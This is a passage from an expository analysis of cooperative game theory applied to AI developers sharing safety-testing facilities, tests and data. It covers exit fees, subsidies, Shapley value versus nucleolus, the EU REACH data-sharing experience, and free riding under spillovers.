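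Developers could write this into a contract as a deposit. Each would place $500,000 with the body that runs the facility and forfeit it on leaving, so a departing pair would lose $1 million. A body that held shared incident reports could also penalize developers who left by cutting off their access. *Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (2012) describes a similar penalty for radio transmitters, in which the receiver can punish a group that leaves by refusing to decode signals the group sends at a higher rate.

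However, a deposit binds only those who have paid it. A and B would each get 2 in the grand coalition but 2.5 as a pair that never joined, so they may refuse to sign. They are more likely to sign early, before anyone knows which two would pair up. If each developer is equally likely to be left out, it can expect two-thirds of 2.5, or about 1.67, from waiting, which is less than the 2 it would get by joining.

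*Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019) explains that the smallest fee is zero or negative when the core is non-empty. A negative fee is a safety margin. If the large facility cost 6, the three would save 9 and the smallest fee would be −1. With an equal split, a pair would lose 1 by leaving. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) gives a formula for this margin in communities that share energy, including ones with admission fees.

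### A public grant: the cost of stability

An outsider could instead reward the developers for staying. The cost of stability is the smallest payment that, added to v(N), makes the core non-empty. It equals P − v(N), which is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 in the facility game. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, the outsider pays the coalition as a whole, and only if nobody leaves. For example, a government could offer the three developers a grant of $1.5 million towards a facility that all of them use. Each would then gain $2.5 million, as much as it could get in a pair, so the grant, unlike a deposit, removes the reason not to join.

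Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, ask how much of a bill the players can share without anyone leaving. For the large facility, the developers would together bear at most $7.5 million of the $9 million bill, and the grant would cover the rest. When the core is non-empty, the same calculation shows how much additional cost the coalition can bear. If the facility cost only $6 million, the coalition could bear up to $1.5 million in legal and security costs before it became unstable.

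The grant would be larger than the $1 million of extra spending it prevents. A government would therefore need another reason to pay, such as being able to compare safety test results across all three companies.

In other games the grant could be much larger. Suppose a government will award a $12 million testing contract to any consortium that includes a majority of five developers. Three developers could take $4 million each, whereas an equal split among all five would give each $2.4 million. Keeping all five together would require paying each of them $4 million, or $20 million in total, so the grant would have to be $8 million. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* gives upper limits for superadditive games. The grant never needs to exceed v(N), the amount all the players earn together, if the players are identical, or (√n − 1) × v(N) for n players of any kind. For six different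 developers, the second limit is about 1.45 times v(N).

Inequalities collected by Zou and colleagues imply that, in a superadditive game with n developers and an empty core, the grant is between n/(n − 1) and √n times the smallest exit fee. For the three developers in the facility game, these limits are 1.5 and about 1.73. The fee there is 1 and the grant is 1.5, which is the lower limit. For six developers, the limits are 1.2 and about 2.45.

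### Combining the two

An outsider can also use a smaller fee together with a smaller grant. *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation* (2018) introduces a function ω(z), the smallest subsidy that stabilises the grand coalition when leavers pay a penalty z. For the facility game it is

ω(z) = 1.5 − 1.5z, for z between 0 and 1.

| Exit fee for any coalition | Grant needed | Net gain per developer |
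|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

So each $1 million in fees saves $1.5 million in grants, even though nobody pays the fee while the coalition holds. But the saving comes from the developers, who gain less as the fee rises, so they would prefer the grant.

Qi's *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems* describes a way to fund the subsidy with a tax. In its example, players share machines, and a small increase in the price of using a machine raises exactly enough money to keep them together. The same can work for the facilities. Suppose a government charges $1 million for every testing facility, large or small, and returns the money if all three developers share one. They then pay $9 million in total, or $3 million each. Two developers who left would pay $5 million for a small facility and $1 million in tax, which is also $3 million each, so they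 would gain nothing by leaving. The subsidy uses no taxpayer money.

The tax also applies to a pair that never joined, which solves the problem with the deposit. But it requires a government with the power to tax all the developers, wherever they build. The tax would also make testing more expensive for any developer outside the coalition, who might then test less.

### What a non-empty core leaves open

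A non-empty core does not guarantee that the grand coalition will form. If the large facility cost 6 and the three developers saved 9, each one's stable share could be anything from 1 to 4. They would still have to agree on a division, and each could hold out for 4. With two developers, the core is non-empty whenever there is a gain to share. If the testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned in 2026 was worth more than working separately, and if they could have paid each other, then a stable division existed and the deal failed for some other reason.

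Bargaining may not lead to the core, either. Suppose that A and B propose to split the 9 equally and leave C with nothing. This division is outside the core, because A and C could leave together and share 5, giving A slightly more than 4.5 and C the rest. But every division in the core gives A and B at most 4 each, so neither would accept one in place of the proposal, and C cannot improve its share alone. No division in the core therefore dominates the proposal, so the core is not a "stable set" as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues provide an algorithm that checks whether a game's core is a stable set.

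Stability can also depend on a single member. In an example from Shapley and Shubik, four players are worth 2 together and any three are worth 1. Any two of A, B and C are also worth 1, but D and one partner are worth nothing, so D seems to add little to any small group. If all four players take ½ each, no coalition gains by leaving. If D goes out of business, however, the other three have only 1 to divide, and any two of them can get all of it without the third, so the remaining coalition has an empty core.

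Finally, a stable division may be very unfair. Suppose only A has a site secure enough for a facility, and the site has room for just one other developer. A and B together save 5, A and C together save 5, and all three together also save 5. The only division in the core gives all 5 to A. If B asked for 1, A could turn to C, who would accept less. B and C therefore get nothing, even though A needs one of them to save anything.

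## Pooling arrangements that are always stable, and how they share the cost

Checking whether a game is balanced requires knowing the value of every coalition, and nobody has those values for AI developers. Several kinds of arrangement do not need the check, because the way they create value guarantees a non-empty core whatever the exact figures. It usually also suggests a rule for sharing the cost.

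### Convex games

A game is convex if a developer adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, if S contains T and developer i belongs to neither,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

The facility example fails this test, since the second developer to join adds $5 million and the third only $1 million.

Cross-testing could pass this test. Suppose that each pair of developers who test each other's models gains $2 million in total, whatever other developers do. The second developer to join then adds $2 million, the third adds $4 million and the fourth adds $6 million, because each newcomer forms a pair with every existing member.

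Every convex game has a non-empty core, and the proof constructs a stable division:

1. Let the developers join one at a time, in any order, and pay each what it adds on arrival. The payments sum to v(N).
2. Take any coalition S. When a member of S arrives, the group already there includes all the members of S who came earlier, and perhaps some outsiders.
3. By convexity, the newcomer adds at least as much to that group as it would add to the earlier members of S alone. Summed over S, the payments come to at least v(S), so S has no reason to leave.

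Being last is usually best in a convex game, so developers would quarrel over the order. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over all n! orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that exclude i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Since every order gives a division in the core, so does the average. In the cross-testing example, the Shapley value splits each pair's $2 million equally.

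Hosting can also produce a convex game. Patanè, Kiedanski and colleagues (2022), in *Coalitional Game-Theoretical Approach to Coinvestment with Application to Edge Computing*, studied a network owner and several companies that want to run services on computers at the owner's sites. Only the owner can host the computers, and each company's revenue does not depend on which other companies take part. They proved that the game is convex and that the Shapley value gives the owner half of the total.

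A developer with the only site secure enough for dangerous tests would be in a similar position. Suppose A has such a site, it has room for everyone, and B and C would each save $5 million by using it. The total saving is $10 million, of which the Shapley value gives $5 million to A and $2.5 million each to B and C. When the site had room for only one guest, the only division in the core gave A everything.

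### Tiered test suites: the airport game

The airport game is named after the problem of setting landing fees. Large aircraft need a long runway, which small ones can also use, so the airport must decide how much each should pay. Developers would face the same problem if they needed test suites of different sizes.

Suppose A needs a suite that costs $2 million, B one that costs $5 million and C one that costs $9 million, and each larger suite contains the smaller ones. They would spend $16 million building separately, but together they need only C's suite, which costs $9 million. Equal dues of $3 million would drive A away, since A can build its own suite for $2 million. They can avoid this by dividing the cost of each part among the developers that use it.

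| Part of the suite | Cost ($ million) | Users | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | 2 | A, B, C | 0.67 |
| Tests that B and C also need | 3 | B, C | 1.50 |
| Tests that only C needs | 4 | C | 4.00 |

A pays about 0.67, B pays 2.17 and C pays 6.17. Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen showed in 1973 that this rule gives the Shapley value, which is what each developer would pay on average if they arrived in random order and each paid for whatever was still missing. The first user of each part would pay for it, and every user is equally likely to be first, so on average the users split its cost equally.

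The game is convex because a part that costs c saves a coalition c for every user after the first. A developer therefore adds at least as much savings by joining a larger coalition as by joining a smaller one inside it. This holds for each part separately, so the suites can overlap in any pattern, as long as an extra user does not crowd out the others. Software usually meets this condition, but a secure facility with a limited number of rooms does not.

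### Pooled compute and staff: linear production games

In a linear production game, which Owen introduced in 1975, players have resources that they can combine in fixed proportions to produce something of value. A coalition's worth is the greatest value its members can produce with their pooled resources.

Suppose developer A brings 6 units of compute, and developers B and C bring 2 units of staff each. A safety test needs one unit of each resource and is worth $1 million. Together, the three developers can run 4 tests, with 2 units of compute to spare. A can run 2 tests with either B or C, but B and C can run none without A.

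Owen's rule pays members for their resources at shadow prices. The shadow price of a resource is the value that one more unit would add. Here another unit of compute would add nothing, while another unit of staff would allow one more test. The prices are therefore 0 for compute and 1 for staff, so A gets nothing and B and C get 2 each.

Such payments are always in the core. At shadow prices, the resources that go into a test cost at least as much as the test is worth. Any coalition therefore receives at least as much for its resources as it could produce with them on its own. The payments to all the developers add up to exactly v(N), by the duality theorem of linear programming.

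Yet no test can run without A. Other divisions in the core give A anything up to the whole value of 4, because the only cap on B's and C's shares is 2 each. The Shapley value gives A 2 and the others 1 each. Shadow prices do not reflect that A is indispensable, because they measure the value of one more unit of compute, not of all six units.

The price rule can also reward a developer for contributing less. If A brought only 3 units of compute, compute would be scarce, so its price would rise to 1 and the price of staff would fall to 0. A would then get 3 and the others nothing, even though the coalition would run one fewer test. Under the Shapley value, A would get about 1.67 by bringing 3 units, which is less than the 2 it gets by bringing 6.

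A would lose its bargaining power if a fourth developer, D, also had 6 units of compute. B, C and D could then run all 4 tests without A, so every division in the core would give A nothing. D would get nothing for the same reason.

### Safety data: data games

Developers could also pool incident records and test results. *Data games* (Dehez and Tellone, 2008) models firms that pool data of this kind. Copying the data costs nothing, but an owner can deny others access. The cost C(S) of a coalition is what its members would have to spend to reproduce the data that none of them holds. All the firms together hold all the data, so C(N) = 0 and they only have to decide who should compensate whom.

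The core of a data game is never empty, because it always includes free sharing of data. Members then pay nothing, so a coalition could not lower its costs by leaving, and it might have to reproduce data it had been getting free.

Suppose only A holds certain incident records, which would cost $3 million to reproduce. A and B both hold the same test results, which would cost $12 million to reproduce. C has no data. Under the Shapley value, each developer owes $5 million, an equal share of the $15 million total replacement cost, and the owners of each dataset receive equal shares of its cost as credit.

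- A owes 5 and gets credits of 3 and 6, so it receives 4.
- B owes 5 and gets a credit of 6, so it receives 1.
- C owes 5 and gets no credit, so it pays 5.

This division is outside the core. A and C have all the data between them, so they could leave B out and save the 1 it receives. In the core, nobody earns anything from data that two developers hold, and A can receive at most 3, for the records only it has. *On compensation schemes for data sharing within the european REACH legislation* (Béal and Deschamps, 2014) compares this to two shops that sell the same product. A copy costs nothing to supply, so each owner undercuts the other until the price is zero.

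Data games make two assumptions that are less realistic for AI developers. The first is that an owner loses nothing when a rival uses its data. If sharing harmed the owner enough, free sharing would no longer be in the core. The second is that every firm must have the full set of data, so missing data are worth whatever they cost to reproduce. A developer that can sell its model without the missing data will pay at most what they are worth to it, though free sharing would remain in the core in that case.

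### The Shapley value or the nucleolus

The main alternative to the Shapley value is the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. For any allocation, a coalition's margin is what its members receive minus what they could get by leaving. The nucleolus is the allocation that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It is in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

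| Arrangement ($ million) | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered test suites: dues | A 0.67, B 2.17, C 6.17 | A 1, B 2, C 6 |
| Compute and staff: gains | A 2, B 1, C 1 | A 2, B 1, C 1 |
| A's site with one spare place: gains | A 3.33, B 0.83, C 0.83 | A 5, B 0, C 0 |
| Shared data: payments | A receives 4, B receives 1, C pays 5 | A receives 2, B pays 1, C pays 1 |

With the tiered suites, A's share of the cost under the nucleolus is 1, because A and its partners gain equally from A's membership at that share. A saves 1 compared with building its own suite, and B and C together save 1 compared with pooling without A.

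The choice matters most for shared data. Under the nucleolus, B pays as much as C even though B owns data worth 12 and C owns none. Dehez and Tellone consider outcomes like this unfair and argue that falling outside the core is no reason to dismiss the Shapley value. Their argument is persuasive if members cannot leave, but in a voluntary coalition A and C can drop B even if the Shapley payments are fair.

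Béal and Deschamps trace the difference to two principles. Removing data that several members hold leaves the nucleolus unchanged. Under the Shapley value, the price a member pays for data it lacks does not depend on how many others hold that data. So developers would have to decide whether to pay one another for work that more than one of them has done. Paying would reward duplication, but refusing to pay would penalise a developer that did the work before it knew a rival had done it too.

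A coalition that sets dues by the Shapley value can calculate them separately for each project and add up the results, which generally does not work for the nucleolus. The Shapley value also has simple formulas for tiered tests and shared data, so members can check their own bills. The nucleolus is safer when members can leave easily. A coalition could start from the Shapley value, check whether any group would do better alone, and adjust the dues only if one would.

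Both rules depend on the accuracy of the figures that members supply. As Dehez and Tellone point out, a firm pays less under the Shapley value if its data would cost more to replace, and agreeing on these costs is the hardest part in practice.

### How chemical firms shared safety data

*Data games* was a response to REACH, a European Union regulation that took effect in June 2007. With some exemptions, REACH requires a firm to register data on a chemical's properties before selling more than one tonne of it a year in the EU. During a transitional period that ended in 2018, firms that wanted to register the same substance had to join a forum, answer one another's requests for data and normally register jointly through a lead firm. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) settled disputes over compensation.

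Most firms complied. According to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), ECHA had received more than 54,000 registration files for about 14,000 substances by April 2016. Only 61 data-sharing disputes had reached ECHA by January 2017, though some involved groups of more than 70 companies. About 700 registrations still breached the duty to register jointly in 2016.

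More firms were probably dissatisfied than filed formal disputes. National authorities told the Commission that firms often complained of high or unexpected prices, poor communication and risks to confidential information. At least one firm accused the lead registrant of denying it access in order to restrict competition. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* lists missing cost breakdowns, unjustified annual price increases and prices that did not depend on tonnage among the most frequent complaints in the first 25 disputes. Firms that handle larger quantities have to submit more data, so a flat price is like charging A for C's test suite.

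The European Commission tightened the rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016), noting that data sharing had fallen short of expectations, which had especially hurt small and medium-sized firms. The regulation required agreements to list the cost of each item and limited each firm's share to the cost of the information it had to submit. If firms could not agree on a formula, each would pay an equal share of the costs required for its participation. Earlier members would get refunds when others joined.

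Applied item by item, these rules give the same dues as the airport game. If only A and C had built the tiered suite, A would have paid 1 and C 8. If B then joined and paid 2.17, A would get back 0.33 and C 1.83, so each would end up paying its Shapley dues. Early industry reactions suggested the new rules made costs more transparent, especially for smaller firms, although some existing members complained about the work of itemising them.

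Keeping the data current proved harder than collecting them. As of May 2016, firms had never updated about 64 percent of the registrations submitted since 2008. According to Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA publishes five year REACH and CLP review*, a 2021 ECHA report found that firms that had registered together did not always keep contributing to updates, because they had little incentive to. Late updates were still a problem in ECHA's next report, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). The Commission's 2018 review also noted that firms were increasingly reluctant to serve as lead registrant. AI developers might find upkeep even harder, since new models can make a test suite obsolete within months.

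REACH is encouraging evidence that competitors can share safety data on a large scale, but weak evidence that they would do so voluntarily, because a firm that refused to register lost its market. From January 2016, ECHA's system also stopped firms from registering separately if a joint registration already existed. Chemical safety data was also easier to pool than AI test results would be. A toxicity study of a substance is useful to every firm that sells it, whereas a test result for one developer's model may provide little information about another's. Developers could more easily share the tests themselves than the results.

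### What removes the guarantees

Linear production games assume that developers can divide their resources as finely as they like, but a coalition can't open part of a facility. In the facility location game, players choose which sites to open and then pay to connect each user to a site. For AI developers, the connection cost could be the expense of adapting a testing centre to a company's software and security rules.

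Suppose there are three possible testing centres, each of which costs $2 million to open. Each centre suits a different pair of developers, who can connect to it for $1 million each, while the third developer would have to pay $3 million. One developer can then open and connect to a centre for $3 million, and two can share one for $4 million. All three have to spend $7 million, whether they open one centre or two. No pair will pay more than $4 million, so the three developers will pay at most $6 million in total, and the core is empty. As with the small facilities, the core would be non-empty if they could pay for half of each centre, which would bring the total down to $6 million. It would also be non-empty if everyone could connect to the same centre for $1 million each, since the total would be $5 million.

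Overlapping skills can make a game non-convex while leaving its core nonempty. In the earlier cross-testing example, each developer's suite had an independent 60 percent chance of catching a dangerous flaw. Suppose each developer values catching the flaw in its model at $10 million, every member of a coalition tests every other member's model, and running the tests costs nothing.

| Members | Chance of catching the flaw in a given model | Total gain over testing alone | Gain added by the last member | Gain per member |
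|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 10.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 15.0 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The fourth developer adds less than the third because the other developers' suites already catch most flaws, so the game is not convex. But the developers are interchangeable and the gain per member keeps rising as the group grows, so an equal split is stable.

Overlap does more damage to stability when members work on a single task whose value counts only once. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) studies AI agents whose contributions shrink as others with similar skills join. The theorem that puts the Shapley value in the core does not apply there, and the paper leaves open when the core is non-empty. Diminishing returns imply that the core is empty if any skills overlap, because all the agents together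 are then worth less than the sum of what each is worth alone, so no division can give every agent at least its value alone.

Two developers could face the same problem if they checked an outside company's model for a fee. Suppose each would find flaws worth $6 million to the client, and half of those flaws were the same. Their joint report would be worth $9 million, but they could charge $12 million in total for separate reports if the client didn't compare them before paying. Pooling would then make sense only if it saved more than $3 million in staff time.

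Uncertainty weakens the guarantees too, because developers must commit money before they know what the work will be worth. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025) extends the hosting model to uncertain revenues and calculates a lower bound on the probability that no group would do better by leaving. In the paper's simulations, the bound reached 1 when the companies were of similar size. When revenues were highly variable, it could be too low to be informative, even though the investment was likely to be profitable for every member.

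## Spillovers to outsiders and free riding

All the arrangements described so far rest on the assumption that what a coalition can secure depends only on its members. This is often false for safety work, because a published method or a prevented accident also helps developers who contributed nothing. A developer may therefore do best to free ride while the others pool their work. Such free riding can undo a grand coalition that would otherwise be stable.

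### Why v(S) is incomplete

In an earlier example, A and B could share one suite of biological-weapon tests that cost $10 million to build. Suppose a third developer, C, would gain $13 million from having such a suite. If C builds its own, it nets $3 million. If A and B publish theirs, C spends only $1 million fitting it to its own model and nets $12 million. So v({C}) could be $3 million or $12 million, depending on what A and B do. If they publish, C also has no reason to join them, since members would have to help pay the $10 million.

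Preventing an accident benefits others even if nobody publishes anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, a firm that averts a disaster also protects its rival from it. Faster progress on safety would not necessarily end the race, though. If the danger rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

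*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons to expect large spillovers from safety research and too little investment in it. Safety research mostly produces intangible assets such as algorithms, which economists find spill over to other firms more often than other assets do. Much of its cost is also fixed and paid upfront, before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. The paper concludes that developers probably undersupply exploratory safety research in particular.

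### The partition function

A partition is a way of dividing all the developers into separate coalitions. The partition function, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963, assigns a worth V(S; P) to each coalition S within each partition P that contains it. If a vertical bar separates the coalitions, C's position in the example is:

- V(C; A | B | C) = 3
- V(C; AB | C) = 12

C benefits when A and B merge, which is a positive externality. If their merger made C worse off, the externality would be negative. If a coalition's value never depends on how outsiders are grouped, the partition function reduces to the characteristic function.

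A partition function takes far more information to fill in. For six developers, it has 674 values instead of 63.

### What a leaver expects the others to do

With externalities, a group thinking of leaving the grand coalition has to predict how the remaining developers will react. Each assumption about their reaction turns the partition function into a characteristic function, which has its own core.

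- Under the alpha assumption, the others do whatever hurts the leavers most. This gives the alpha-core.
- Under the gamma assumption, the others split into single developers, each of which does what is best for itself. This gives the gamma-core.
- Under the delta assumption, the others stay together as one coalition. This gives the delta-core.

The alpha assumption is the oldest, going back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, points out that more than 400 of their book's 740 pages concern zero-sum games. The assumption makes sense in those games, because whatever hurts the leavers helps the outsiders. In other games, the outsiders may have to hurt themselves to hurt the leavers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw this problem but kept the assumption, hoping that success in applications would justify it.

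### A public-good model with five developers

Suppose that each of n developers contributes some amount q of safety work, at a cost to itself of q²/2. Every developer, in a coalition or not, gains an amount equal to the sum of all n contributions. The members of a coalition choose their contributions to maximise their joint payoff. Ray analyses the same model with regions that control pollution.

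1. In a coalition with s members, one more unit of work benefits each member by 1, so it is worth s to the coalition. The cost of the next unit is q. Each member therefore contributes q = s.
2. The coalition contributes s × s = s² in total, and each member bears a cost of s²/2.
3. If the developers form coalitions of sizes s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, a member of a coalition of size s gets s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ² − s²/2.

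With five developers, full cooperation gives each one 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. If they all work alone, each contributes 1 and gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The table also covers cases where some of them form one coalition and the rest work alone.

| Members of the coalition | Total contributed | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
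| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| None (all work alone) | 5 | – | 4.5 |

Outsiders always do better than members, because they enjoy the same total and bear a smaller cost. But everyone gains as the coalition grows, so an outsider wants many others to join while it stays out.

Whether the grand coalition is stable depends on how a departing group expects the others to respond. The next table gives the payoff per member of a departing group of size s. The group gains by leaving an equal split only if this payoff exceeds 12.5. The alpha assumption is that the others respond in the way that hurts the group most. Here that means contributing nothing, so each leaver gets s²/2.

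| Developers who leave together | Others contribute nothing (alpha) | Others split up (gamma) | Others stay together (delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

No group gains by leaving under the alpha or gamma assumption, so both cores contain the equal split. The gamma-core also contains very unequal divisions. The five developers earn 62.5 in total, and any four of them could secure only 36 by leaving, so a single developer could get as much as 26.5.

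The delta-core is empty. Each of the five developers could get 16.5 by leaving on its own, so keeping them all in would take 82.5, but the coalition has only 62.5 to divide. Side payments among the developers cannot help, because each has the same incentive to leave. An outside party would have to add a grant of 20, almost a third of what the coalition earns.

### The largest coalition that no member wants to leave

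If the grand coalition breaks up in this way, a smaller one may survive. Suppose a coalition has s members, the other n − s developers work alone, and if one member leaves, the rest stay together.

1. A member gets s²/2 + (n − s) by staying.
2. If it leaves, the remaining members contribute (s − 1)², and it gets (s − 1)² + (n − s) + ½.
3. Staying is at least as good when s²/2 ≥ (s − 1)² + ½, which simplifies to (s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0.

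So no coalition of more than three members is stable, however many developers there are. With three members, each gets a payoff of 6.5 whether it stays or leaves. With four, a member could raise its payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving.

A coalition of three out of five raises the developers' total payoff from 22.5 to 40.5, which is 45 percent of the possible gain. The two developers outside the coalition receive two-thirds of that increase. With ten developers, a coalition of three achieves only 12 percent of the possible gain. The limit of three comes from the assumed cost function, so it is not a forecast for the AI industry. The same payoffs support either a coalition of everyone or a coalition of three, depending on how the others react when a developer leaves.

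### Which assumption suits AI developers

The alpha assumption is a poor fit here, because the other four could hurt a leaver as much as possible only by abandoning safety work that benefits them. Each would then get at most 1 from the leaver's contribution, instead of the 9 it could get by continuing that work.

The gamma assumption is more plausible for joint pauses than for shared tests or incident reports. If one developer leaves a pause and speeds ahead, the others may see little point in holding back and resume development too. Shared tests and incident reports, however, remain useful to the developers that still share them. In the model, the remaining four would each get 9 by staying together and only 4.5 by splitting up. Existing coalitions have also continued even though some developers stayed outside.

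Developers could try to make the gamma assumption true by signing a contract that lapses if anyone leaves. A leaver would then expect 4.5 instead of 16.5. But once someone left, the other four would want to sign a new contract among themselves, and a developer who foresaw this would not take the threat seriously.

Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, argues that coalition formation is an infinitely repeated game, which could give the remaining players a reason to split up. Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, describes such a game, in which each player announces whether it wants to stay alone or join with others. If everyone ends up alone, the talks start again, so splitting up can lead back to full cooperation. In the five-developer model, the remaining four would each lose 4.5 in the year they split up, but they would gain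 3.5 in every later year if all five then reached an agreement. Patient developers might accept that, but they would still spend a year with much less safety work, which is a large risk if the danger is near.

Ray gives a different reason why a leaver might not get 16.5. Once one developer has left for good, each of the remaining four gets 9, but one of them could get 10.5 by leaving too. The other three would then stay together, assuming that an indifferent developer prefers the larger coalition. Because the coalition of four would break up in this way, the original leaver should expect 10.5, which is less than the 12.5 it had in the grand coalition of five. No developer therefore gains by leaving, and the grand coalition is stable.

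Applying this reasoning to other numbers of players gives an irregular pattern:

| Developers | Coalitions that Ray's analysis predicts |
|---|---|
| 3 | One of 3 |
| 4 | One of 3, and 1 alone |
| 5 | One of 5 |
| 6 | One of 5, and 1 alone |
| 7 | One of 5 and one of 2 |
| 8 | One of 8 |

Full cooperation next occurs with 13 developers and then with 20. Ray proves that the largest coalition always contains more than half of the players, so this analysis is more optimistic than the one that limits coalitions to three. But it assumes that agreements are irreversible and that every developer can work out the whole chain of departures. With six developers, the model predicts a coalition of six if leavers expect the others to split up, five if they expect them to regroup as Ray describes, and three if they expect them to keep cooperating.

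A developer may also be unsure how the others will group themselves if it leaves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let leavers assign probabilities to the possible groupings. Suppose a developer in the group of five thinks the other four will stay together with probability p and otherwise split up completely. It expects 4.5 + 12p from leaving, so it stays if p is at most two-thirds. With ten developers, the limit falls to about 56 percent.

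Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that, when players are identical, a core exists if leavers think the others are unlikely enough to stay in large groups, and less likely to do so as the number of players grows. They justify this assumption by the difficulty of coordinating many players. That argument is weak for frontier AI, where a handful of companies would already have a contract, shared tools and staff who know one another. For testing and research, it seems safest to assume that the others would keep cooperating after some members leave.

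None of this arises with only two developers, because a developer that leaves faces one other developer rather than a group. Ray and Vohra (2013) note in *Coalition Formation* that two players in their framework always end up cooperating fully if both gain from it, even with externalities. They find that with three or more players, permanently binding agreements can easily leave some of the gain unrealised, even when everyone has full information. Letting the players renegotiate solves this in some cases, but not in general.

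### When the gamma-core is non-empty

The developers in the example are identical, but the gamma-core can also be non-empty when developers differ. *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game* (Helm, 2001) proves that the game is balanced in a simple economy whose members affect one another through pollution. The proof assumes that outsiders respond individually, as in the gamma assumption, and otherwise needs only standard convexity conditions (roughly, that further effort costs more or helps less). *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games* (Stamatopoulos, 2018) extends the result to games, including public goods games, in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and the sum of everyone's actions.

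The proof uses the timetables of part-time coalitions introduced earlier. For a public good, it works as follows:

1. Take any balanced timetable, and calculate each developer's average contribution across the coalitions it works in.
2. Let all the developers work together full time and contribute these averages. Developers contribute more as members than as outsiders, so the total is at least as high as the average total that each developer saw while it was working in its own coalitions.
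3. Contributing a steady average costs no more than alternating between high and low amounts, because further work becomes more costly.
4. The grand coalition can therefore match or beat the timetable. Since this is true of every balanced timetable, the game is balanced.

For example, three developers could each spend half the year paired with each of the others. Each pair contributes 4 (2 per member) and the outsider contributes 1, so a member gets 5 − 2 = 3. If all three worked together and still contributed 2 each, each would get 6 − 2 = 4. If they contributed 3 each, each would get 4.5.

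Stamatopoulos assumes that a further contribution is worth less to a player when the total is already high. In the five-developer model, it is worth the same whatever the total, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the direct calculation gives the same answer.

These results are reassuring because developers differ greatly in size and in what they stand to lose. However, the results depend on the gamma assumption, which says that when some developers leave the coalition, the rest all split up. When mergers benefit outsiders, as they do with safety spillovers, this is the worst case for those who leave. The gamma assumption is therefore the one most favourable to stability, short of assuming that the remaining developers deliberately do harm.

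### Superadditivity and convexity with externalities

Without externalities, superadditivity guarantees that the grand coalition produces at least as much as any other grouping. *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (Hafalir, 2007) shows that a natural extension of superadditivity does not guarantee this when externalities are present. The extension requires that two coalitions never lose by merging while everyone else's grouping stays the same, but it does not account for the merger's effect on everyone else.

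Suppose three developers each earn 5 from their own safety standards. If two of them merge their standards, customers come to expect the joint version, and the third developer's standard loses much of its value.

| Grouping | Worth of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| A pair and one alone | 11, 2 | 13 |
| All three together | 14 | 14 |

Each merger benefits those who merge. Two single developers raise their combined payoff from 10 to 11 by merging, and the pair and the third developer then raise theirs from 13 to 14. Yet the final total of 14 is less than the 15 the three earned apart, because the first merger lowered the outsider's payoff by 3 and raised the pair's by only 1.

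This cannot happen when spillovers are positive. A merger then never lowers the joint worth of those who merge or the worth of anyone else, so the total cannot fall as coalitions merge into the grand coalition. If safety work mainly helps outsiders, the problem is therefore that each developer would prefer to let the others do the work, not that full cooperation might be wasteful.

Hafalir's remedy is a stronger condition, similar to convexity. For any coalitions S and T, and any grouping P of the developers in neither,

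V(S ∪ T; P) + V(S ∩ T; P, S∖T, T∖S) ≥ V(S; P, T∖S) + V(T; P, S∖T),

where S∖T contains the members of S who are not in T. This condition makes the grand coalition efficient and, as Chander notes, the gamma-core non-empty. The public-good model always satisfies it. If S and T have c members in common, and a and b members of their own, the left side exceeds the right by ab((a + b)/2 + 3c), which is never negative. But a developer in the group of five can still get 16.5 by leaving if the others carry on. So even this kind of convexity does not rule out free riding.

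Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, propose a stricter definition of convexity that also compares coalitions that expect different groupings of the outsiders. They treat a coalition as larger if it has more members or if its outsiders are more divided. Under this definition, a game is convex if gaining members or having the outsiders divide further adds at least as much to the worth of a larger coalition as to that of a smaller one.

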